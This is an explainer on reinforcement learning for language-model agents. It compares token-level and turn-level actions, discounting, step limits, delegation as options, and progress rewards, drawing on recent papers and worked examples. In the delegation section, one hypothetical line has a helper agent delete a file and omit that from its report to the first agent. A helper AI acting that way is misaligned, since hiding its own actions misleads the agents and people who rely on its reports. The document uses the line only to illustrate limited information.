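| Turn | $x$ open config $e$ $o$ | 8080 $e$ | Finished | 1 |
| Token | $x$ | open | $x$ open | 0 |
| Token | $x$ open | config | $x$ open config | 0 |
| Token | $x$ open config | $e$ | $x$ open config $e$ $o$ | 0 |
| Token | $x$ open config $e$ $o$ | 8080 | $x$ open config $e$ $o$ 8080 | 0 |
| Token | $x$ open config $e$ $o$ 8080 | $e$ | Finished | 1 |

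At the turn level, every transition includes a response from the environment. At the token level, the environment responds only after $e$, and every other token is simply appended. The text of the file enters the state all at once. Its tokens are not actions, because the policy did not choose them. (Definitions vary here. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, count the environment's feedback as part of the action, which obscures the fact that the policy gives it no probability.)

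If the agent had answered without opening a file, the turn-level model would contain a single decision. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeeUPO* that a one-turn task modelled this way is a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with one choice and one reward. At the token level, the same task is still a series of decisions.

### When both levels give the same value

The model generates the text in the same way whichever unit a researcher picks. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

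$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L_t} \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,i-1}).$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of output $a_t$, and $L_t$ is the number of tokens in $a_t$, including $e$. Suppose the model outputs "open" first with probability 0.8, continues with "config" with probability 0.75, and then always ends the output. The probability of this first turn is $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 1 = 0.6$.

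Substituting this product into the probability of a trajectory only regroups its factors, so a complete attempt is equally probable in both models. If $\gamma = 1$ and the rewards are the same, the attempt also has the same return. The state at the start of each turn then has the same value in both models, because a state's value is the average return from it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this result, assuming that both levels use the same stopping rule and that the history includes any remaining token budget.

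The numbers for the example work out as follows. With probability 0.2 the model opens the README file instead, and with probability 0.2 it guesses a port without opening anything. It answers correctly 90 percent of the time after opening the configuration file, 50 percent after the README and 10 percent after a guess. At the turn level, the value of the starting state is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66.$$

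At the token level, the state after "open" has the value $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The starting state has the value $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, as before. The token-level model therefore includes a value of 0.8 halfway through the output, where the turn-level model has no state.

### What a discount per token changes

The equality fails when $\gamma$ is below 1 and one model discounts per token while the other discounts per turn. In the example, the reward arrives with the fifth token, which is in the second turn. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the token-level return from the start is $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$ and the turn-level return is 0.99. The gap is small only because the outputs are short. With two outputs of 500 tokens each, the token-level return is $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004, while the turn-level return is still 0.99.

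A discount per token can also reverse the ranking of two outputs. Suppose a final answer of 200 tokens is right with probability 0.9, and a hasty one of 20 tokens is right with probability 0.5. With a discount per turn, the long answer is better. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, the long answer is worth $0.9 \times 0.99^{199} \approx 0.12$ and the short one $0.5 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.41$. A developer who chose this discount to discourage slow attempts would instead discourage careful writing.

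The two levels agree again if the token-level model applies the discount only when an output ends. They also agree if the turn-level model multiplies later rewards by $\gamma^{L_t}$ for an output of $L_t$ tokens and discounts a reward on the last token accordingly. The first option, which sets $\gamma = 1$ within outputs, is simpler, and recent token-level training methods for agents generally use it.

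### The case for turns

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that token-level states are hard for a critic to learn from. A critic is a model that predicts values, and the training algorithm PPO uses it to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. The state grows by one token at a time within a reply, but by a whole block of text from the environment between replies. Li and colleagues expect a critic trained on this mixture to drift towards averaged values that fit neither kind of change well. At the turn level, every transition adds one complete reply and one block from the environment.

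In Turn-PPO, the critic predicts one value just before each reply, and all tokens in the reply share one advantage. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy, and Turn-PPO applies this limit to the probability of the whole reply instead of to the probability of each token. It uses the same amount of compute as token-level PPO.

The table gives average rewards from experiments with small Qwen models. GRPO, the third algorithm, has no critic and estimates advantages by comparing several attempts at the same task.

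| Environment | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO came first in all five rows, but it led token-level PPO on WebShop by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the averages have no error bars. The Sokoban gaps are large enough to take more seriously. The crashes are weak evidence on whether turns work better than tokens as actions, because token-level PPO trained without crashing in the same settings. Li and colleagues also tuned the discount for Turn-PPO but found that token-level PPO needed it fixed at 1, so some of the gap may come from tuning. They tested only two environments, which they acknowledge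 as a limitation.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared turn-level and token-level PPO on four environments, and which did better depended on the environment. With a reward only at the end, Turn-PPO solved 78 percent of Sokoban puzzles and token-level PPO solved 35 percent. On ScienceWorld the figures were 51 and 41 percent. On WebShop token-level PPO did better, whereas Li and colleagues had found a small lead for Turn-PPO there.

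Treating turns as actions may help, where it does, because an agent's prospects mostly change when a tool returns something. Ren and colleagues examined a critic that predicted a value before every token of a search agent's output. Across 2,048 attempts, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 percent of the variation in its predictions within an attempt. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a critic that failed to detect important tokens would also give nearly constant predictions within a turn.

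Ren and colleagues also construct a case where the critic's errors within an output push training in the wrong direction. The first of four tokens chooses between two commands, with expected rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, and the other three tokens don't affect the reward. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start, but after the first token it predicts 0.35 for the better command and 0.65 for the worse. If PPO relies partly on these predictions, as it does in common settings, it can estimate an advantage of about −0.05 for the better token, although the true advantage is +0.05. A turn-level estimate gets the sign right because it uses only the values at the start and end of the turn. The errors within the output also cancel in token-level PPO if it uses the final reward in full instead of relying on intermediate predictions.

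Larger actions alone do not make training stable. Hu and colleagues proved that token-level PPO converges to the best policy on multi-turn tasks if its critic is perfect. Some methods that treat whole outputs as actions, and compare attempts instead of using a critic, have such a guarantee only for one-turn tasks. A perfect critic is a strong assumption, so the proof doesn't show that tokens are better in practice, but it does show that the choice of action is separate from the choice of training algorithm.

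### The case for tokens

Turn-level training gives every token in a turn the same advantage, even if some tokens helped and others hurt. Suppose the agent in the port example opens the README. This output has an action value of 0.5, so its advantage is $0.5 - 0.66 = -0.16$, and turn-level training assigns −0.16 to both "open" and "README". At the token level, "open" raises the value from 0.66 to 0.8, an advantage of +0.14, and "README" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, an advantage of −0.30. The ending token leaves the value at 0.5, so its advantage is 0. Ren and colleagues prove that, with exact values and $\gamma = 1$, the token advantages always add up to the turn's advantage, as they do here.

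Turn-level credit for "open" is still correct on average. After "open", the model writes "config" three quarters of the time, which gives the turn an advantage of $0.9 - 0.66 = 0.24$. The rest of the time, the turn's advantage is $-0.16$. The average credit for "open" is therefore $0.75 \times 0.24 - 0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.14$, which equals its token-level advantage. Exact token values would reduce noise, because "open" would get the right credit in every attempt. That could greatly reduce the data needed when an output has hundreds of tokens, provided the critic's values inside the output are accurate enough.

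Treating each token as an action is also convenient because software for training language models on single replies already does so. To extend that software to agents, a developer can keep most of the code and exclude the environment's tokens from the training loss, as Li and colleagues describe.

Wei and colleagues show that departing further from this setup can reduce accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a separate language model scoring each turn. When they used token-level PPO over whole attempts and placed each score on the last token of its turn, the model answered an average of 44.7 percent of questions correctly across seven question sets. When they cut the attempts into separate one-turn examples, with the same kind of scores, accuracy fell to 29.3 percent. The model often earned high scores for individual turns but still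 gave wrong answers. Cutting the attempts also lowered accuracy, from 43.2 to 33.5 percent, when the only reward was for the final answer. The cut examples treat each turn as an independent task, which a turn-level MDP does not, so these results are a reason to keep the connection between turns, not a reason to avoid turn-level actions.

### Methods that use both levels

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) combined the two levels before Turn-PPO. It trained a critic to value whole utterances and used those values to guide a policy that learned token by token. Two methods from October 2026 go further by also estimating credit for individual tokens.

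VETTA trains one critic with two outputs, a value before each reply and a value before each token. It then gives token $i$ of turn $t$ the advantage

$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha \left( A_{t,i}^{\text{tok}} - \bar{A}_t^{\text{tok}} \right),$$

where $\bar{A}_t^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in the reply and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the token-level part. Subtracting the average means that tokens can gain or lose credit relative to one another without changing the average for the reply. With $\alpha = 1$, the output that opened the README gives "open" an advantage of about +0.03, "README" −0.41 and the ending token −0.11. The average is −0.16, the same as the turn's advantage. The mixture is a compromise, since the ending token gets some blame for a choice it had no part in.

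VETTA beat both single-level methods on all four environments, but often not by much. Its success rate on Sokoban was 84.9 percent against 78.1 for Turn-PPO with a reward only at the end, and 80.7 against 78.7 with rewards along the way. On ScienceWorld it was 52.2 against 50.7. The Sokoban error bars cover repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training, so gaps of one or two points may not be reliable. VETTA also used a much shallower critic than the single-level methods, and this change alone raised success in separate tests. When Chen and colleagues gave all three methods a full-depth critic, VETTA still did best on household tasks and shopping.

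Their tests on WebShop suggest that the critic's training matters as much as the unit of credit. With a critic trained on both levels, the success rate was 67.4 percent for credit by token and 59.8 percent for credit by turn. With a critic trained only on the level in use, it was 44.8 percent for tokens and 68.0 percent for turns. The centred mixture reached 72.8 percent, while simply adding the two advantages gave 55.0 percent.

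Ren and colleagues' Multiscale Policy Optimization combines the levels with nearly the same formula. It uses a single set of token-level predictions and, like Turn-PPO, measures how an update changes the probability of the whole output. The table gives the percentage of search questions from three benchmarks that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly in one attempt.

| Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
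|---|---|---|---|
| Per token (standard PPO) | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| Per turn only | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| Both levels | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |

Moving from tokens to turns helped a little, and adding differences within each turn helped considerably more. Part of the improvement comes from how the method limits updates. When it tracked token probabilities separately, the BrowseComp-Plus score fell from 48.1 to 45.7 percent. Ren and colleagues trained each variant once and reported its best checkpoint. The gains were more uneven for a 30-billion-parameter model, where the method beat its best competitor by 3.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus but only 0.1 on HLE.

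Together, the experiments support assigning some credit to whole turns, but they don't show that assigning credit within a turn doesn't help. The gains from combining the levels are promising, but they come from few training runs with models of modest size.

### Actions that last several turns

Some decisions commit an agent for longer than one turn. For example, the coding agent might ask a second agent to find the change that broke a test, then wait for a report. The second agent may take dozens of turns before the first acts again.

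Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the notion of an action to cover such cases, and called the extended actions options. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) defines an option by three parts: the states where it can start, a policy that acts while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In the example, the option can start whenever the first agent can delegate. Its policy is the second agent, and it stops when that agent returns its report.

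A process in which actions can last different numbers of steps is a semi-Markov decision process. If option $\omega$ starts in state $s_t$ and lasts $k$ steps, the expected return from choosing it is

$$Q(s_t, \omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) \right].$$

The sum covers rewards that arrive while the option runs, and $V(s_{t+k})$ is the value of the state where the first agent takes over again. The expectation is also over $k$, because the length of the search isn't known in advance.

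Suppose the delegated search takes 5 turns or 20 turns with equal probability, earns no reward itself and leaves the first agent in a state worth 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, delegating is worth

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.99^5 + 0.99^{20}}{2} \approx 0.71.$$

If the first agent did the search itself, it would need 10 turns and reach a state worth 0.85, so doing the search would be worth $0.85 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.77$, which is more than delegating it. But a developer who counted the delegation as a single step would value it at $0.8 \times 0.99 \approx 0.79$ and conclude that delegating is better. The count has to include the second agent's turns whenever the discount represents elapsed time or effort. With $\gamma = 1$, the duration has no effect unless some reward depends on it.

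A turn is an option made of tokens. It can start wherever the model is about to write, its policy is the model's choice of the next token, and it stops at the ending token. This is why a discount of $\gamma$ per token becomes $\gamma^{L_t}$ for a turn of $L_t$ tokens.

Delegation also limits what each agent knows. *Learning to Hand Off* (2026) models teams in which, for example, a planner passes a task to a coder and the coder passes code to a tester. The agents share only the messages passed between them, whereas the standard theory of options assumes that the decision-maker sees the full state each time it chooses. In the delegation example, the first agent reads the report but not the commands behind it. If the second agent deleted a file and left that out of the report, the value of the first agent's history is an average over cases with and without the deletion.

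An agent can also pursue options without delegating. In *HiPER* (2026), the model decides at each turn whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, then chooses its next action. A subgoal can therefore last any number of turns. The state has to include the current subgoal, because two attempts with the same record but different subgoals may continue differently.

### Where reasoning text fits

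Many models write private reasoning before a command, and the environment receives only the command. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes this as sampling a reasoning text $y$ and then an action $a$ that depends on it. If only the command counts as the action, its probability is

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h, y).$$

The probability of a command alone is a sum over every reasoning text the model could have written before it, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real model. Treating the reasoning and the command as one action avoids this sum, because their joint probability is a product of token probabilities. However, the same command with different reasoning then counts as a different action. Two such actions have the same value if the harness deletes the reasoning before the next turn, because the model continues from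 the same text, but their values can differ if the reasoning stays in the context.

Reasoning can instead be treated as a separate action that changes only the agent's own state. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines a "thought MDP" of this kind, whose state is a pair $(s, \tau)$, with $s$ for the environment and $\tau$ for the agent's thoughts. A thought action changes only $\tau$ and earns no reward, while an ordinary action changes only $s$. A token-level MDP contains both kinds of action, but a turn-level MDP combines them in one output.

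Hanna and Corrado prove that, with $\gamma$ below 1, a perfect policy never thinks, because it could immediately take the action it would have reached by thinking and receive the reward sooner. Thinking helps only when the policy acts better from another thought state. Suppose the best immediate action has an expected return of 0.5, but the same model would have an expected return of 0.8 after writing a plan. With $\gamma = 0.99$, writing the plan has a value of $0.99 \times 0.8 \approx 0.79$, so it is the better action. The theorem assumes that a policy can choose any action in any state, which may not be possible for a language model with a fixed amount of computation per token.

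To check whether thoughts can raise a language model's expected return, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers. When the prompt contained only the question, every model's accuracy was below 8 percent. When the prompt also included the partial sums, accuracy rose from 5 to 96 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0 to 49 percent for Llama-2-7B. The researchers supplied correct partial sums, so each model had only one addition left to do. The experiment shows that starting from a state with helpful thoughts can greatly raise expected return, but not that these models would have produced those thoughts on their own.

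Treating thoughts as separate actions also requires deciding how to discount the time they take. Hanna and Corrado discount thinking and acting equally, but they suggest using $\gamma^{1/k}$ for a thought that takes $1/k$ as long as an ordinary action. They also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for a project in a container but not for an auction or a flight booking, where the price may change before the agent finishes thinking.

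Reasoning text can dominate training because there is so much of it. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that it made up 85 to 97 percent of the tokens that small models wrote in four environments. The paper's method gives less weight to reasoning tokens in training and more to uncertain tokens in the command. With PPO, it raised final success on Sokoban from 26 to 38 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model, and on Sudoku from 16 to 81 percent for a half-billion-parameter model.

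He and colleagues argue that most of the useful training signal is in the command. In Sokoban, a frozen model's average uncertainty about the command tokens correlated (0.54) with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle, but its average uncertainty about the reasoning tokens did not. However, averaging over a long reasoning text could hide a few decisive tokens, and a reasoning token can affect the reward only through what the model writes later. The results support giving less weight to reasoning in these environments, where commands are short, but they don't establish that the choice of reasoning matters less than the choice of command.

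## Rewards, task endings and discounting

Most training setups give an agent a reward of 0 until the end of the attempt and then a single score for the result, whether an action is a token or a whole model output. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, an attempt lasts at most $T$ turns, and then a verifier (a program that checks the result) scores it. In the household tasks that *SAPO* (2026) describes, the outcome reward also arrives at the end of the attempt. For the coding agent, the verifier is a set of tests.

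A verifier can score the whole trajectory, while the reward function $R(s,a)$ of an MDP takes only one state and one action. When the state is the history, the verifier's score can be written as $R(s,a)$ at the final step, because the final history and the final action together contain the whole trajectory.

A score of 1 or 0 is simple to define but can be hard to learn from. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it provides no learning signal when all of them fail. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability 0.04, all eight fail 72 percent of the time.

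In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. The model scored 4 percent before training. It reached 4.2 percent with a reward only for passing every test, and 22 percent with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Rewards based on tests written by other language models gave 7.2 and 9.3 percent. The comparison may favor the reward for the share of tests passed, because Wang and Ammanabrolu say they report that same share as the score on SWE-Gym. They also evaluated on only 25 tasks.

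### How an attempt ends

An agent can end an attempt by submitting its work or declaring the task complete. The harness can also end it when the agent reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 turns on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. An error such as a container crash can also end an attempt, but a failed command usually doesn't, because the error message becomes the agent's next observation.

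In an MDP, each of these endings leads to a terminal state. The agent takes no actions and receives no rewards after reaching that state, so its value is zero. Submitting is also an action, and its value is the probability that the work passes as it stands. The agent should keep working only if some other action has a higher value.

If an attempt crashes because of something the agent did, such as filling the disk, a reward of 0 is appropriate. If the machine failed for an unrelated reason, a developer may prefer to discard the attempt. But long attempts have more chances to crash, so discarding crashed attempts leaves too large a share of short ones in the data.

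### Step limits

Suppose the coding agent has made an edit that is correct with probability 0.6, and that it gets no reward unless it submits before its turns run out. Running the test takes one turn and reveals whether the edit works. If it doesn't, the agent can use another turn to make a second edit, which is correct with probability 0.5. Submitting also takes a turn.

| Turns left | Value of submitting now | Value of running the test first |
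|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 |

The project's files can be identical in all three rows, yet the best action differs, so a state that omits the number of turns left lacks the Markov property. For this reason, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) writes the value as $v_\pi(s, T-t)$, where $T-t$ is the remaining time.

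A timeout looks random to an agent that can't tell how much time is left, and its apparent probability in a given state depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent never leaves its starting state, one in every $T$ steps there ends the attempt, but if it always leaves at once, no attempt ends there.

In one of Pardo and colleagues' test problems, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches its exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the exit is one place away and one step is left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, the car should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved forward, which succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Overtaking straight away succeeds with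 probability $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$. An agent given the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risks in this way.

A language model agent can often work out from its history how many turns remain. If the limit is the same in every attempt, the agent only needs to count the turns so far. Otherwise, the instruction has to state the limit. In the Turn-PPO experiments on WebShop, Li and colleagues used a prompt that sets a limit of ten actions and tells the agent to buy the first product it sees when fewer than three remain. If the harness cuts old turns from the context, the agent can no longer count them, so the harness has to state how many there were.

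Some limits exist only in training. A benchmark that fails every attempt longer than 50 turns has made the limit part of the task, and an unfinished attempt should then get 0. But a developer might stop training runs at 50 turns to save money, although the finished product will have no such limit. Suppose an attempt stops there in a state from which the agent would have succeeded with probability 0.7. Recording 0 would teach the agent that this state is worthless. Pardo and colleagues instead add the estimated value of the last state to the return:

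$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_{T-1} + \gamma^{T-t}\, \hat V(s_T).$$

With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the limit was treated as part of the task, the robot instead learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out and fall over, which is the right behaviour if only the distance covered by then counts. The correction requires an estimate of the last state's value, which PPO's critic supplies. GRPO has no critic, so it usually has to score the unfinished attempt as it is.

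The size of the limit can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on text games that take four steps to solve. It solved 55 percent of them with a limit of 6 steps, 73 percent with 8 and 88 percent with 16. The 15-point gain beyond 8 steps looks meaningful, although they describe it as negligible. Some of the overall increase comes from having more steps, since the untrained model also improved, from 5 to 17 percent. On SWE-Gym, the trained model solved 3 percent of tasks with a limit of 10 tool calls and 22 percent with 40. The longer attempts also had twice the token allowance, so the number of calls may not explain the whole difference.

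### Three meanings of the discount factor

The discount factor is first of all a weight on delay. If the only reward is $R$ at the end of an attempt of $T$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-1-t} R.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, a reward delayed by 10 turns keeps $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ of its value. If each turn has 500 tokens and the same discount applies per token, the reward keeps $0.99^{5000}$, or about $10^{-22}$, of its value, which is why Li and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at 1 for token-level PPO. A discount of about 0.99998 per token would be equivalent to 0.99 per turn.

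A discount also keeps infinite sums finite. If an agent could earn up to $R_{\max}$ at every step forever, its undiscounted return might have no limit. With $\gamma$ below 1, the return is at most

$$R_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that monitors a server and earns 1 for every hour without a failure needs discounting or something similar to keep its return finite, unless the job has an end date. A coding agent with a turn limit can use $\gamma = 1$ without mathematical difficulty. For example, if its only reward is 1 for a passing submission, its return can't exceed 1.

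The third meaning of $\gamma$ is the probability that the task continues after each step. With probability $1-\gamma$ it stops instead, and no more rewards follow. The probability that it is still running after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$, so a reward $k$ steps away contributes $\gamma^k$ times its size to the expected total. The expected discounted return of a task without this chance of stopping therefore equals the expected undiscounted return of the same task with it. The task would last 100 steps on average at $\gamma = 0.99$, and 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

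This interpretation helps check a proposed discount. A developer who sets $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn for a task that needs 30 turns is training the agent as if something would probably interrupt it before it finished. If the sandbox crashes on 1 percent of turns, the transition probabilities already include that risk, and adding $\gamma = 0.99$ would count it twice. A constant discount also doesn't match a step limit, which can't end the attempt before the last permitted step and always ends it there.

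### What changing the discount does in practice

The usual choice is $\gamma = 1$. Yang and colleagues report in their survey that nearly all frameworks for training language models use it and that researchers rarely try other values. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also calls it typical for agents that receive a reward only at the end.

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, object that this choice removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. They attribute it partly to GRPO, which in its usual form treats the whole interaction as one action and so has no later steps to discount. (A developer could still reduce the final score according to the number of turns before comparing attempts.)

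Whether an incentive to be quick is helpful depends on what the extra turns achieve. Suppose $k$ more turns raise the probability of success from $p$ to $q$. With a reward of 1 at the end, and ignoring variation in length, they raise the discounted return only if

$$\gamma^k q > p.$$

Liu and colleagues tested the discount on a game where extra turns achieve very little. The agent has to guess a number from 1 to 50, and after each wrong guess it learns whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several discounts, and lower values of $\gamma$ led to fewer turns, approaching what they give as the optimum, $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$. (Exact binary search takes 4.9 guesses on average and never more than 6.)

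The inequality predicts this. An inefficient search also finds the number eventually, so $q$ is hardly larger than $p$ and the extra turns are not worth taking at any $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 1$, a win in 12 turns and a win in 6 earn the same final reward, so the reward does not favor the faster win.

In short tasks, a mild discount makes little difference. Li and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn was relatively stable and worked best for Turn-PPO on WebShop. With at most ten actions, the final reward keeps at least 91 percent of its weight at the first action. Their test covered one small model in one environment, so it is weak evidence that other agents should use 0.99 instead of 1.

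Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, also preferred a discount, for a model that solves maths problems by running code over at most three turns. The average score on two benchmarks was 45.4 with $\gamma = 0.5$, 45.1 with 0.7, 46.9 with 0.9 and 46.2 with 1. Their full method also gives failed attempts partial credit for code that resembles the code in successful ones. The run with $\gamma = 1$ may have lacked this credit, because its reported scores are identical to those of a run without it. The advantage of 0.9 may therefore not come from discounting alone. When they changed only the discount, with no partial credit, discounting lowered the average from 46.2 to 45.3. All these differences are small enough to be noise.

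The differences on AppWorld are much larger, and $\gamma = 1$ does better. Ma and colleagues trained models with a method that also rewards partial progress. Moving from $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn to $\gamma = 1$ raised the share of completed tasks from 68.5 to 71.5 percent for the model with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2 to 78.2 percent for the one with 9 billion, and from 65.1 to 78.7 percent for the one with 35 billion. Each figure averages three training runs. The smallest model's gain is about the size of the variation between its runs, but the other two gains are less likely to be noise. The same change also improved a different method with the same progress rewards at the two larger sizes, by about 6 and 17 points.

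Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, so that reward's contribution to the return of earlier turns is multiplied by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, each added turn cuts the contribution by 5 percent, whether the turn was idle or a sensible check. When all attempts at a task had succeeded, the shortest received the highest average credit in over 90 percent of cases. Recalculating with $\gamma = 1$ reduced this share to between 5 and 16 percent.

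The agents did learn to take fewer turns, and they completed fewer tasks:

| Model | Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
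| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The penalty that discounting puts on longer attempts may not fully explain the lower success rate. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model took about seven more turns without discounting than with it, and succeeded twice as often. Since $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$, seven extra turns should be worthwhile even at $\gamma = 0.95$ if they raise success by a factor of 1.43 or more. An agent that maximised its discounted return would probably have kept them. The calculation is rough because the average turn counts include failed attempts, but it suggests that the way the training method used the discount caused some of the drop in success.

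This has two likely causes. The method adds a credit for the whole attempt to a credit for each turn but discounts only the second, so the two conflict. It also compares each turn with an average over all turns of all attempts at the task, which makes early turns in long attempts look bad. When Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt had succeeded, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 73.6 percent, about halfway between the two main results.

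A discount well below 1 is therefore most likely to help when the agent would succeed anyway but wastes turns, as in the guessing game. It is likely to hurt when tasks are long and extra checking or repair raises the chance of success, as on AppWorld. The two experiments also had different goals. Liu and colleagues wanted fewer turns, while Ma and colleagues measured only whether the agent completed the task.

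Developers who care about cost can penalize each turn, as Sokoban does for each move. With a discount and a reward of 0 for failure, an attempt that can't succeed is worth 0 however long it runs, but a penalty of 0.01 per turn gives the agent a reason to stop.

### Rewards for partial progress

A final score says nothing about when an attempt went well or badly. Ma and colleagues' solution is to run the acceptance checks after every turn of training instead of only at the end. Let $f_t$ be the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$. The reward for the turn is the change in this fraction,

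$$r_t = c\,(f_t - f_{t-1}),$$

with $c = 0.5$ in their experiments. The agent also receives the usual outcome reward $R$ of 1 or 0 at the end. They count only checks that fail at the start, so $f_0 = 0$.

In the example, a user wants to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two other alarms, named Gym and Work. There are three checks, one for each change. In the attempt below, the agent leaves the Work alarm on and fails the task.

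| Turn | Checks passed | Reward | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Declare the task complete | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.333. An agent that only reads the list and declares the task complete gets 0, and one that makes all three changes gets 1.5. With outcome rewards alone, the partial attempt and the read-only attempt would both get 0. Reading the list gets no reward itself, but its return includes the rewards for the progress that follows, so the agent doesn't learn to skip it. If the agent later switched Gym back on, it would lose the 0.167 it had gained.

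The table below gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that each method completed, all with $\gamma = 1$ for any credit given by turn.

| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best method with outcome rewards only | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

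The last two rows show that the timing of credit matters. Both methods give an attempt the same total score, but only ProCredit assigns progress to the turn that made it. ProCredit's advantage over the best outcome-only method shrinks from 4 points for the smallest model to almost nothing for the largest. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so progress rewards have less missing information to supply.

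ProCredit's turn credits aren't exact advantages, because the method subtracts one average for the whole task rather than the value of the state in which the agent took the turn. In a successful attempt, a late turn gets less credit than an early one because less progress remains, even if both were equally necessary.

More frequent rewards don't always help. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on text games and varied how often it received a reward. With a reward only at the end, the model solved 41 percent of the games. With a reward about every three steps, it solved 29 percent, which was no better than not training at all, and with a reward at almost every step, it solved 58 percent. With a different algorithm, it solved 55 percent at both of the higher reward frequencies and 35 percent with only a final reward.

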